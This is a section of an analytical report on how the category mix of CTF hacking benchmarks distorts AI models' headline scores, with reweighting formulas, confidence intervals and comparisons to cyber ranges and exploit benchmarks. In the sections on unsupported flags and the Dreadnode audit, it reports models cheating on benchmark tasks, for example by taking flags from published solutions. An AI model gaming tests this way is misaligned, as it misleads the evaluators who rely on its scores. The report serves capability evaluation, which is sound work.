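Mass extortion is the hardest profile to assess with these benchmarks because the most relevant category, general skills, is absent from two of them and saturated in the third. Low web and binary exploitation scores are not reassuring, since a gang can enter a network with a purchased password or someone else's exploit and use a model only for the work inside it.

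## Calculating how the mix changes the headline score

The category mix affects the headline score only when a model is better at some categories than at others. A model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in every category scores 60 per cent under any mix. A mix that looks unlike an attacker's work therefore doesn't necessarily make the headline score wrong.

### The formula and its upper limit

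A headline score is a weighted average of category scores. If w_c is a category's share of the challenges and s_c is the model's score in that category, the headline score S is

S = Σ w_c s_c

where Σ means adding up over all categories. Take a benchmark with 75 cryptography tasks and 25 web tasks. A model that solves 80 per cent of the cryptography tasks and 40 per cent of the web tasks scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 per cent.

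Reweighting replaces the shares with weights v_c that the auditor chooses, for example from an attacker profile:

S′ = Σ v_c s_c

If the auditor gives the two categories equal weight, the same model scores 60 per cent.

The difference between the two scores is Σ (w_c − v_c) s_c. Both sets of weights add up to 1, so any weight that one category loses has to go to another. The total amount moved is ½ Σ |w_c − v_c|. The half is there because the sum counts each piece of weight twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. The score changes most if all of this weight moves between the model's best category and its worst, which gives an upper limit:

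|S − S′| ≤ ½ Σ |w_c − v_c| × (highest s_c − lowest s_c)

In the example, a quarter of the weight moves and the category scores are 40 points apart, so the headline score can change by at most 10 points. It changes by the full 10 points because there are only two categories. With six categories, the change is usually well below the limit.

Before testing any model, an auditor can calculate how much weight has moved. The profile for research into unknown flaws is the easiest to use, since only 10 of its 100 points are for work with no specialised CTF category. Leaving out those 10 points and scaling the rest up to 100 gives 33.3 per cent each to web and binary exploitation, 27.8 to reversing, 5.6 to cryptography and nothing to forensics or the catch-all category.

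| Benchmark | Weight moved to match flaw research | Largest change if category scores span 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 54% | 11 points |
| NYU CTF Bench | 40% | 8 points |
| InterCode-CTF | 61% | 12 points |

More than half of Cybench's weight would have to move to other categories to match this profile, but a model that performs about equally well across categories would get a similar score under either weighting.

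### What a high score can hide

The category mix distorts the headline score most when a model solves every task in some categories and none in others. A model that solves no web or binary exploitation tasks can still score up to 75 per cent on Cybench, 71 per cent on NYU CTF Bench and 94 per cent on InterCode-CTF. A model that fails every cryptography, reversing and forensics task can score at most 35, 41 and 39 per cent on the same three benchmarks.

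The same reasoning gives the lowest score a model could have on web and binary exploitation tasks for a given headline score. If these two categories make up a share g of the benchmark, a model with headline score S must have solved at least a fraction (S − (1 − g)) / g of their tasks. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero. For a headline score of 90 per cent, the minimum is 60 per cent on Cybench and 66 per cent on NYU CTF Bench. On InterCode-CTF it is zero, because the model could have failed all six web and binary exploitation tasks and four others.

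A high headline score on Cybench or NYU CTF Bench is therefore some evidence of skill at web and binary exploitation taken together, but much weaker evidence of skill at binary exploitation alone. On Cybench, a model could fail both binary exploitation tasks and still score 95 per cent.

Real models are rarely this lopsided, so the next step is to see what reweighting does to actual results.

### Reweighting the scores of two agents

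*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) gives category scores on NYU CTF Bench for three models, each run with two agents. The models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) are old, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now but useful for practising the arithmetic.

The agents are EnIGMA, which gives the model interactive tools, and D-CIPHER, which splits the work between a planner and an executor. Each agent got three attempts at a challenge, with a budget of about $3 per attempt, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The final set has 180 challenges. The published results are percentages, not counts, but only one set of category sizes fits all the percentages and adds up to 180. The table uses those sizes to calculate how many challenges GPT-4.1 solved.

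| Category | Tasks | Solved with EnIGMA | Solved with D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 50 | 8 (16.0%) | 7 (14.0%) |
| Reverse engineering | 47 | 11 (23.4%) | 7 (14.9%) |
| Forensics | 14 | 1 (7.1%) | 0 (0%) |
| Web | 15 | 3 (20.0%) | 4 (26.7%) |
| Binary exploitation | 34 | 4 (11.8%) | 3 (8.8%) |
| Miscellaneous | 20 | 8 (40.0%) | 5 (25.0%) |
| All | 180 | 35 (19.4%) | 26 (14.4%) |

EnIGMA leads by five points on the headline score. The next table recalculates both agents' scores with other weights.

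| Weights | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own mix | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| All six categories equal | 19.7% | 14.9% |
| Flaw research profile | 18.0% | 16.7% |
| Web and binary exploitation only, half each | 15.9% | 17.7% |
| Web and binary exploitation only, every task equal | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Giving all six categories equal weight changes almost nothing. The flaw research profile cuts EnIGMA's lead to about one point, mainly because it gives web four times its share of the benchmark. When web and binary exploitation each make up half the score, D-CIPHER overtakes EnIGMA.

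That reversal suggests that the agent with the lower headline score is better at exploitation, but it depends on a single web task. With 15 web tasks, each one adds 6.7 points to the web score and 3.3 points to the reweighted score. If D-CIPHER had solved three web tasks instead of four, its reweighted score would be 14.4 per cent and EnIGMA would still lead. If every web and binary exploitation task counts equally, the two agents tie, because each solved seven of the 49.

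In this example, the actual change is much smaller than the upper limit. Switching to the flaw research profile moves 41 per cent of the weight, and EnIGMA's category scores span 33 points, so the limit is 13.5 points. The headline score changes by only 1.5 points because EnIGMA did well on some of the categories that lost weight and badly on others, and these effects mostly cancelled out.

Other features of a test can affect the score more than the mix does. Lee and colleagues built CTFusion to enter agents in live contests, whose challenges are too new to be in a model's training data. The same six combinations of model and agent solved an average of 6.3 per cent of challenges across five contests in 2025, and 14.4 per cent on NYU CTF Bench. The researchers suspect that models had seen some of the older challenges or their solutions in training, but they can't separate this effect from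 differences in difficulty.

A less favourable mix of categories is unlikely to explain the lower average in the live contests. A reweighted score always lies between the lowest and highest category scores. On NYU CTF Bench, the six combinations averaged 4.8 per cent in forensics and more than 10 per cent in every other category. For reweighting alone to bring the overall average down to 6.3 per cent, forensics would need more than 70 per cent of the weight, but all five contests covered a range of categories.

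### How much a few tasks can show

Reweighting often gives the most weight to the categories with the fewest tasks, which makes the score less reliable. A model that solves both of Cybench's binary exploitation tasks scores 100 per cent in that category, but it might have been lucky with the choice of tasks.

Statisticians measure this kind of uncertainty by treating the tasks as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. A model that can solve a fraction p of the pool will solve two randomly chosen tasks with probability p², which is about 2.5 per cent when p is 16 per cent. The standard 95 per cent exact interval excludes true rates at which a result at least this high, or at least this low, would happen less than 2.5 per cent of the time. Two out of two is therefore compatible with any true rate from about 16 per cent upwards.

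The table gives the lowest true rate compatible with a perfect score in each Cybench category.

| Category | Tasks | Lowest compatible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation | 2 | 16% |
| Forensics | 4 | 40% |
| Miscellaneous | 4 | 40% |
| Reverse engineering | 6 | 54% |
| Web | 8 | 63% |
| Cryptography | 16 | 79% |
| All tasks | 40 | 91% |

If a model solved all 39 binary exploitation challenges in NYU CTF Bench, the lower confidence limit on its score would be 91 per cent, so that benchmark is much better suited to measuring performance in this category.

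Imperfect scores have wide intervals too. EnIGMA solved three of the 15 web tasks, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 4 to 48 per cent. D-CIPHER solved four, which is compatible with a rate of 8 to 55 per cent. Both agents attempted the same challenges, so comparing them task by task would be more precise, but a net difference of one task could hardly show that either is better.

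Running a model several times on each task shows how often it succeeds on those tasks, which is useful because the same agent can solve a challenge once and fail it the next time. But even a hundred runs on Delulu and Network Tools wouldn't show how the model would do on a third binary exploitation task.

The intervals are also somewhat artificial, because benchmark builders don't choose tasks at random. An auditor learns more from two very different tasks than from two near copies, and no standard interval accounts for this. The intervals are still a good guard against reading too much into a small category.

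### What filtering does to small categories

Researchers often leave out tasks that don't work in their test set-up. This can remove nearly all of a small category while barely changing the total. In December 2024, Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade Research compared GPT-4's original results on InterCode-CTF with those of their own best agent. Their agent used o1-preview to plan and GPT-4o to act, and had up to five attempts per task.

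| Category | GPT-4, original test | Later agent |
|---|---|---|
| General skills | 20 of 33 | 29 of 29 |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 | 25 of 26 |
| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 14 of 15 |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 | 10 of 12 |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Web | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| All | 40 of 100 | 81 of 85 |

The team removed 15 tasks. Twelve needed internet resources that were unavailable, two needed the ability to see images, and one depended on website data that had since changed. These reasons are sensible, but the removals affected the categories unevenly. Reversing lost one of its 27 tasks, while binary exploitation lost three of its four.

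The binary exploitation score rose from 0 per cent (0 of 4 tasks) to 100 per cent (1 of 1). The first result is compatible with a true rate as high as 60 per cent and the second with a rate as low as 2.5 per cent, so these results don't establish that agents got better at binary exploitation, although they very probably did. The improvement in reversing, from 7 of 27 to 25 of 26, is far too large to be chance.

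The new mix had almost no effect on the later agent's headline score. Its category scores would still give 95 per cent with the original mix, because it did well in every category. When Turtayev and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the 85 tasks with a single attempt each, it again solved 40, which raised its score by seven points to 47 per cent. Applying the new mix to its original category scores gives only 41 per cent. Most of the rise probably came from dropping tasks that GPT-4 had failed, and only about one point from the change in mix.

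Lee and colleagues had similar trouble with NYU CTF Bench. They list 11 challenges that they could not repair, nine of them in web or binary exploitation. Some lacked the files needed to set up a server, and others depended on addresses that no longer worked. Lee and colleagues kept 180 challenges, compared with the 200 that Shao and colleagues validated. The smaller set has 16 per cent fewer web and binary exploitation challenges but only 8 per cent fewer in the other categories. This supports the suspicion that challenges with a live server are more likely to drop out of a benchmark as it ages.

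*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), which compares agent programs, uses 33 of Cybench's 40 tasks. Matching its task names with their Cybench categories shows that five of the seven missing tasks are web, one is binary exploitation and one is cryptography. This subset also shifts the mix towards cryptography, reversing and forensics, which rise from 65 to 76 per cent of the tasks, while web and binary exploitation fall from 25 to 12 per cent. A model that solved no web or binary exploitation task could score 88 per cent on this subset.

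Selecting tasks by difficulty can skew the mix further. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a test of 22 models on Cybench's medium-difficulty tasks. Of the 23 tasks it lists, 13 are cryptography, four web, three reversing and three miscellaneous. None are forensics or binary exploitation, so reweighting could not produce a score for either category.

### Does the skew inflate scores or deflate them?

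Too much cryptography in a benchmark raises the score of a model that is good at cryptography and lowers the score of one that is bad at it. The evidence is mixed on which categories models find easy. If they find these puzzles easier than real exploitation, the skew would make AI look more dangerous than it is.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) is a study of human contests where players use AI. The researchers run the contest programme of a student security society at the University of Warwick. They observed contests in the 2025–26 season, read published benchmarks and interviewed three experienced players and organisers.

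According to the paper, cryptography was the first category AI became able to solve, because its challenges consist mostly of text and code, and a solver can test ideas on its own computer. Binary exploitation stayed difficult the longest, because early models struggled to read compiled programs and couldn't operate a debugger. The paper also concludes from published benchmarks that models are strong at cryptography and forensics and weaker at binary exploitation and disguised programs.

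Lee and colleagues' averages are difficult to reconcile with that conclusion:

| Category | Average across six combinations |
|---|---|
| Miscellaneous | 26.7% |
| Reverse engineering | 18.4% |
| Web | 17.8% |
| Binary exploitation | 10.8% |
| Cryptography | 10.3% |
| Forensics | 4.8% |

GPT-4's original InterCode-CTF results are consistent with this table for cryptography but not for forensics. GPT-4 solved 21 per cent of the cryptography tasks, its lowest score in any of the four larger categories, and 47 per cent of the forensics tasks.

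This is partly because "forensics" or "cryptography" can be much harder in one contest than in another. Practical limits also matter. Lee and colleagues found that agents struggled with forensics files such as disk images and memory copies, some several gigabytes large. In cryptography, agents often wrote scripts that never finished. Across all categories, 45 per cent of failed attempts ran out of money and 30 per cent got stuck, for example when an agent opened a text editor and couldn't leave it. A low category score may therefore reflect a small budget or poor tool use more than a lack of security knowledge.

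The two studies also describe different generations of AI models. Macaulay and colleagues report that at the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, one of the hardest contests, models solved nearly all the binary exploitation challenges, so they had caught up quickly in the category where they had lagged longest. Their claim that models still fail at advanced lattice cryptography also looks out of date, since Claude Mythos Preview has found an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based scheme.

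In Lee and colleagues' data, the six combinations solved 13.1 per cent of tasks in the over-represented categories (cryptography, reversing and forensics) and 12.9 per cent of web and binary exploitation tasks. Over-representing the first group therefore has little effect on the overall score. Good reversing scores made up for poor ones in forensics and cryptography, so comparing only the two groups would miss that moving weight from forensics to reversing would raise the score considerably.

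The task mix lowered the headline score in *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, whose agents between them solved 17 tasks in a 33-task subset of Cybench, or 52 per cent. By category, they solved seven of 15 tasks in cryptography, three of six in reversing, three of four in forensics, all three in web and one of four in miscellaneous, but not the single binary exploitation task. Weighting the categories as the full benchmark does raises the combined score to 56 per cent, because web tasks make up a larger share of the full benchmark. This assumes that the agents would also have solved the five missing web tasks, which three successes don't guarantee.

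An auditor therefore needs the category scores of the particular model and agent to tell whether a skewed headline score is too high or too low. Without them, the auditor knows only that the score may be wrong.

### Current scores on Cybench

Reported Cybench scores now range from under 20 per cent to 100 per cent, depending on the model, the tasks included and the number of attempts. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares CWM, Meta's coding model, with three models of similar strength. *CT0* (2026) collects two years of results on 33 tasks, including those for alias3, a model built for security work. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview on 35 tasks, leaving out five because of limits in its test set-up.

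| Source | Tasks | How a task counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code World Model Preparedness Report* | 40 | Solved in any of 10 attempts | 17–27% for four models |
| Kouremetis | 23 of medium difficulty | Average pass rate | 41.5% on average for 22 models |
| *CT0* | 33 | Solved in any of 3 attempts | GPT-5.5 82%, alias3 85% |
| Anthropic | 35 | Average over 10 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview 100% |

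These results don't form a fair ranking. Allowing more attempts raises a score. In Turtayev and colleagues' test, GPT-4 scored 47 per cent with one attempt and 62 per cent with ten. Excluding passes that involved cheating also lowers Kouremetis's average to 26.1 per cent.

Other teams use still other versions of the benchmark. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses 39 tasks and averages three runs of each. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (2026) uses 43, because nine tasks from GlacierCTF were missing from the online collection and 12 extra tasks had appeared. Without the nine, 11 of the original cryptography tasks remain. Cryptography could make up between 26 and 53 per cent of this version, depending on how many of the 12 extra tasks belong to that category. Two papers can therefore both report "a Cybench score" based on quite different category weights.

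The weights still matter for weaker models such as CWM. If a model solves ten of 40 tasks, most of its score might come from one category, and reweighting could easily halve or double it. Low category scores can also partly reflect refusals, for example if a model solves equations but refuses to attack a website. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* observed that one model, gpt-oss-120b, sometimes gave general advice instead of attempting the solution, which the report treats as a soft refusal.

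### When the weights stop mattering

The strongest models have saturated Cybench. Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 tasks in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored 100 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 per cent and Opus 4.5 scored 89 per cent. Anthropic concluded that the benchmark is no longer informative enough about its most capable models. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security firm Armadin, says his agents beat every public hacking benchmark within four weeks.

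If a model scores 100 per cent in every category, its highest and lowest category scores are equal, so the upper limit in the formula is zero. Any set of weights gives a headline score of 100 per cent, so the share of cryptography in Cybench doesn't affect that model's score.

The formula depends on the category scores, which a total just short of 100 per cent does not determine, because a few failures can all fall in one small category. Sonnet 4.6 fell 4 per cent short, which equals about one and a half tasks out of 35. If all those failures came from binary exploitation, its score there could be very low. Leaving tasks out of a test creates similar uncertainty. Anthropic's 35 tasks could exclude up to five of the ten web and binary exploitation tasks, so the published result guarantees success on only the other five.

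NYU CTF Bench leaves more room for higher scores, at least in reversing, where the models that Benkraouda and colleagues tested still failed many challenges. The weight on reversing would therefore still affect those models' scores.

Saturation also hides differences between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that several benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to their maximum. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but the scores could reflect little of that difference. If two models have both solved every task, reweighting the tasks leaves their scores equal.

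Changing how a benchmark counts success can give scores some room to rise. *CT0* splits Cybench's 40 tasks into 171 guided steps and allows one attempt at each with a small budget. Under these rules, the strongest comparison model scores 56.1 per cent. This makes progress visible again, especially for small models, but the steps still come from the same 40 tasks.

Harder tasks make a bigger difference. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports results from 100 websites and web services that agents attack without source code or hints. A task counts as solved only if the agent proves four successive stages of the attack. In late November 2026 the best model listed, Claude Opus 5, solved 22. BB Arena, which also sells training material for AI, doesn't list Anthropic's Mythos models, so its results may not represent the frontier. Even so, a perfect web score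 on Cybench doesn't mean a model can break into any website.

The other limit is that some intrusion work falls outside every category. A model that solves every Cybench puzzle could therefore have a full score anywhere from 90 to 100 per cent for flaw research, 60 to 100 for state espionage and 20 to 100 for mass extortion. These ranges generously assume that Cybench's puzzles measure the matching work perfectly. Solving more puzzles of the same kind wouldn't narrow them, because all the remaining uncertainty is in the untested work.

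## Testing whether any category predicts success in realistic attacks

The weights in the attacker profiles are judgements about which skills an intrusion needs. Test results could replace some of that judgement. If web scores predicted success in realistic attacks and cryptography scores did not, an auditor could justify giving web more weight without relying on interpretations of incident reports.

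### What a proper test would need

The test requires many models, each with a score in every category, a measure of success in realistic attacks, and a measure of general ability from tasks unrelated to hacking. The attacks can't reuse the CTF challenges, and every model should run in the same agent program with the same budget. Macaulay and colleagues conclude from published benchmarks that giving a model an agent program improves its results more than moving to the next generation of models does. A test that mixed agent programs might therefore compare the programs rather than the models.

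General ability has to be in the analysis because stronger models tend to be better at everything. Suppose cryptography scores have a correlation of 0.8 with attack success, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both also have a correlation of 0.9 with general ability, the cryptography score may only reflect which models are strong overall. A partial correlation removes the effect of general ability:

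r = (r_ca − r_cg × r_ag) / √((1 − r_cg²)(1 − r_ag²))

Here c is the category score, a is attack success and g is general ability. With the numbers above, r is (0.8 − 0.81) / 0.19, or about −0.05, so the cryptography score adds almost nothing beyond general ability. If the two correlations with general ability were only 0.7, r would be 0.61, and the cryptography score would be a useful predictor even after accounting for general ability.

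A test needs about 30 models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a partial correlation of 0.5. With six models, a rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same models, has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Scores also have to vary between models. If every model scores 100 per cent in a category, that category can't predict which models will succeed in an attack, and if every model fails the attack, there are no differences in success to predict.

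Nobody seems to have published a test of whether scores in any category of hacking challenge predict success in realistic attacks. Lee and colleagues' category scores cover only three models, and most results from realistic attacks come without category scores for the same models. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, write that current benchmarks give limited guidance on which AI agents will do best against real targets.

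*One Capability or Many?* (2026), which studies economic benchmarks for AI, is a useful model. It tests for common factors behind the scores and also tests how well the scores predict other results. The two kinds of test lead to different conclusions, so an auditor who finds that all hacking categories share a common factor would still need to check whether each category's scores predict success in realistic attacks.

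### What agents do in each category

Milner and colleagues' audit of 1,435 attempts shows how agents' behaviour differs by category. It covered three American models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8) and three Chinese ones (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2). All six used the D-CIPHER agent on 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a HackTheBox collection. The researchers' system, CTF-ABACUS, reconstructed each attempt from its log, and AI judges assigned each step to a phase of a standard penetration test and to a specific technique.

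| Phase | Share of steps | Techniques seen | Most common technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 52% | 71 | Probing a live service (27%) |
| Vulnerability analysis | 19% | 126 | Depends on the category (none above 18%) |
| Exploitation | 15% | 66 | Writing a script to solve the challenge (40%) |
| Post-exploitation | Under 2% | 12 | Reading the captured flag (80%) |

Agents used the widest variety of techniques when looking for the flaw, and the techniques depended on the category. Outside web challenges, they mostly exploited the flaw by writing a script. Scores in those categories therefore all depend partly on programming ability, which is a reason to expect them to rise together. Any skills specific to a category are probably used in finding the flaw.

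Milner and colleagues also sorted the attempts by the shape of their path. In some, at least 80 per cent of the moves between phases went forwards. In others, between 50 and 80 per cent did, and the rest made no net progress. The researchers then measured how strongly this shape was associated with the category, the benchmark and the model, using a statistic called Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² / (n × (k − 1)))

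In this formula, χ² measures how far the counts differ from those expected if the two variables were unrelated, n is the number of attempts, and k is the number of groups in the variable with fewer groups, here three. V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for complete association.

| Path shape compared with | Claude as judge | GPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Benchmark | 0.29 | 0.28 |
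| Model | 0.08 | 0.10 |

With almost 1,400 usable attempts, chance alone would give a V of about 0.06 for the model, so which model attempted a challenge made very little difference to the shape of the path. The category made a moderate difference, though part of that may be due to the benchmarks, which differ in difficulty and in their mix of categories.

These figures support reporting scores by category, because different categories lead agents to work differently. They don't show which category predicts success in an attack, because V here measures the route an agent took, whether or not it got the flag, and the study has no realistic attacks for comparison.

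### Flags that no attack produced

Category scores can't predict much if they are unreliable, and the same logs suggest that many are. Of the 1,056 flags the agents recovered, 72.9 per cent followed an attack that the agent carried out. The 115 flags that models worked out by reasoning made up another 10.9 per cent. The remaining 16.2 per cent were supported by neither an attack nor reasoning, and this share ranged from 8.6 per cent on CTFTiny to 31 per cent on Cybench.

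Most of the unsupported flags were exposed somewhere the agent could read them. This happened in 151 cases, compared with 17 where the model remembered the flag or looked it up. One exposed flag belonged to Robust CBC, the cryptography task that took the fastest human team almost 25 hours, and all six models recovered it without carrying out the intended attack. Weighting Cybench by difficulty would have given them a lot of credit for cryptography they hadn't done.

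Counting only flags that models obtained by executing an attack lowered every model's score by 17.4 to 22.6 per cent. The reductions were similar, but they changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the original and corrected scores was 0.60 overall, ranging from −0.06 on the HackTheBox challenges to 0.88 on Cybench.

The median model recovered only 36 per cent of Cybench's flags, compared with 79 to 87 per cent on the other three benchmarks, which is low for such strong models. The test set-up probably explains some of this. Each attempt had a limit of $3, and some targets were unreachable. In the Cybench task Back to the Past, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't connect to the website it was supposed to attack, so it took the flag from the organisers' published solution on GitHub. Five of the six models also took part in *Every Model Cheats*, where they passed a median of 13 out of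 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks (57 per cent) after being told not to cheat.

That audit, by the security company Dreadnode, shows how noisy the scores are. Its agents could search the web, and when their instructions didn't forbid cheating, 21 of the 22 models cheated at least once and 37.1 per cent of all passes involved cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 tasks, but Opus passed only eight without cheating, while GPT-5.5 passed 15. Even where no cheating occurred, a model's result on a task differed from one set of instructions to another 18.9 per cent of the time. Dreadnode estimates that two runs of the same model can differ by chance by about four of the 23 tasks, or 17 percentage points.

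Noise of this size would hide all but the strongest links between categories and attacks, especially for small categories.

### Short tasks compared with whole attacks

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the same models on both short tasks and simulated intrusions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 self-contained tasks in vulnerability research, reversing, web exploitation and cryptography, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines. In one range, The Last Ones, the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines and has to complete a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

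The comparison covers two models whose developers let anyone download them.

| Model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

Both models did worse on the range than expected from their short-task scores. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range, so its short-task score didn't predict its rank there. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. The comparison has no category scores, so it can't show whether web results, for example, would have predicted range performance better than the total did.

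GLM-5.2's general ability may have predicted its result on the range better than its performance on short tasks did. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 also scored significantly below Opus 4.6 on a software-engineering test that CAISI created. Its result on the range fits CAISI's assessment better than its short-task result does, but this is only one model.

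Short tasks no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both had success rates near 100 per cent on even the longest of these tasks. On the range The Last Ones, Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, but equally good models would show a gap at least that large by chance more than a third of the time. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol has since beaten Claude Mythos 5 on The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

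*AgentCyberRange* comes closer to testing whether one kind of hacking predicts another. It scores six models separately on breaking into web applications and on spreading through a network from an initial foothold. The web part has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real applications, and the network part has eight ranges with 156 machines. The table gives averages over three runs without hints.

| Model | Web exploitation | Work inside the network |
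|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

The two orderings are almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.99. This is the best evidence that different hacking skills improve together, and it suggests that a web score could rank models for work inside a network. But the single-run results give a correlation of only 0.61, below the 0.89 needed for statistical significance with six models. The builders also left out 12 network attempts that Opus 4.7 refused to continue on safety grounds.

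GPT-5.5 is only slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 at web exploitation but scores twice as high inside the network. The web results alone would show which model is better but understate how much more dangerous it is.

The agents' failures help explain why a puzzle score might not predict success in realistic attacks. Agents spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness. In one range, they broke into a company wiki but failed to search it properly for the passwords that led to the next machine. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in tests of ten models on ten CTF challenges run on virtual machines. The best model completed 35 per cent of the checkpoints on average, and agents did worst when a task needed unusual discoveries or a long series of adjustments.

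Models can sometimes make such connections outside a simulation. AISI reports that, in a separate experiment, a frontier model found a way for an ordinary user of a real cloud system to reach other users' data. The attack chained five independent steps and cost less than £150 in computing to find. One success doesn't show how reliably models can do this, but it makes the weak results on earlier ranges less reassuring.

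### Exploits for real software

Another outcome to predict is success on benchmarks built on real software. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) gave models 898 known flaws, each with an input that triggered it, and asked for an exploit that ran unauthorised code. The flaws came from ordinary programs, the browser component that runs JavaScript, and the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Models had two hours per flaw, with the standard defences and the AI companies' safety filters switched off.

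| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | Browser (185) | Kernel (193) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The top three models were well ahead on ordinary programs and in the browser, which again suggests a shared underlying ability. Mythos Preview leads overall, but GPT-5.5 solved almost twice as many kernel tasks and would come first if those tasks carried about 60 per cent of the weight. When the researchers turned the standard defences back on, GPT-5.5 still led on kernel tasks, by eight exploits to three. Of the 186 flaws that at least one of these two models exploited, both exploited only 91.

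The Cybench tasks in the Dreadnode audit were mostly cryptography and included no binary exploitation, while every ExploitGym task would count as binary exploitation in a CTF. Comparing results on the two is therefore a reasonable check on whether a benchmark dominated by cryptography predicts exploitation. The next table shows each model's total honest solves across the audit's three sets of instructions, out of 69 attempts, beside its results on real software.

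| Model | Honest Cybench solves (of 69) | ExploitGym exploits (of 898) | AgentCyberRange, inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48 | 120 | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44 | 15 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42 | 7 | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 36 | 4 | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 12 | – |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 23 | – | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22 | – | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18 | 54 | – |

Across the six models with ExploitGym results, the rank correlation between Cybench and ExploitGym is only 0.26. Nearly all of the disagreement comes from GPT-5.4, which has the fewest honest Cybench solves but came second at writing exploits. Without it, the correlation is 0.7. Cybench's correlation with work inside the network is also 0.7, over five models. None of these figures is statistically significant, and the studies used different agents, time limits and safeguards. GPT-5.4 also cheated so often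 in the first round of the audit that its honest solves may understate its ability.

Claude Opus 4.7's results suggest that relying on any single category is risky. It solved the most reversing challenges of the four models that Benkraouda and colleagues studied most closely, yet it produced only seven exploits in ExploitGym. Reversing scores are a poor measure of persistence, and Wang, Schiller and colleagues found that the model often gave up early after deciding that a flaw wasn't exploitable.

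A model's score on one part of a task can be an equally poor guide to its score on the whole task. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) tested models on 615 flaws in two ways. In the easier version, the agent received an input that triggered the flaw and only had to repair the program. Of five combinations of model and agent, GPT-5.2-Codex scored lowest, at 58.5 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 82.3 per cent. In the full version, the agent had to find a flaw before repairing it. GPT-5.2-Codex was the best at producing an input that crashed the program, at 30.2 per cent, and Opus 4.5 came third. The rank correlation between repairing a known flaw and producing a crash was −0.1.

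Repairing software is a defender's task, so this doesn't test a CTF category directly, but it does show that general ability doesn't determine how models rank, even on closely related work. BountyBench, another benchmark of real software, is less useful here because it has only 40 tasks, the same number as Cybench.

A June 2026 test on 300 servers covered the most models. According to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026), researchers gave 19 models general hacking tools but no information about the vulnerabilities. Each server ran one vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones, so the agent had to work out which to attack. Success rates ranged from 10.7 to 69.3 per cent and rose with the models' general capability.

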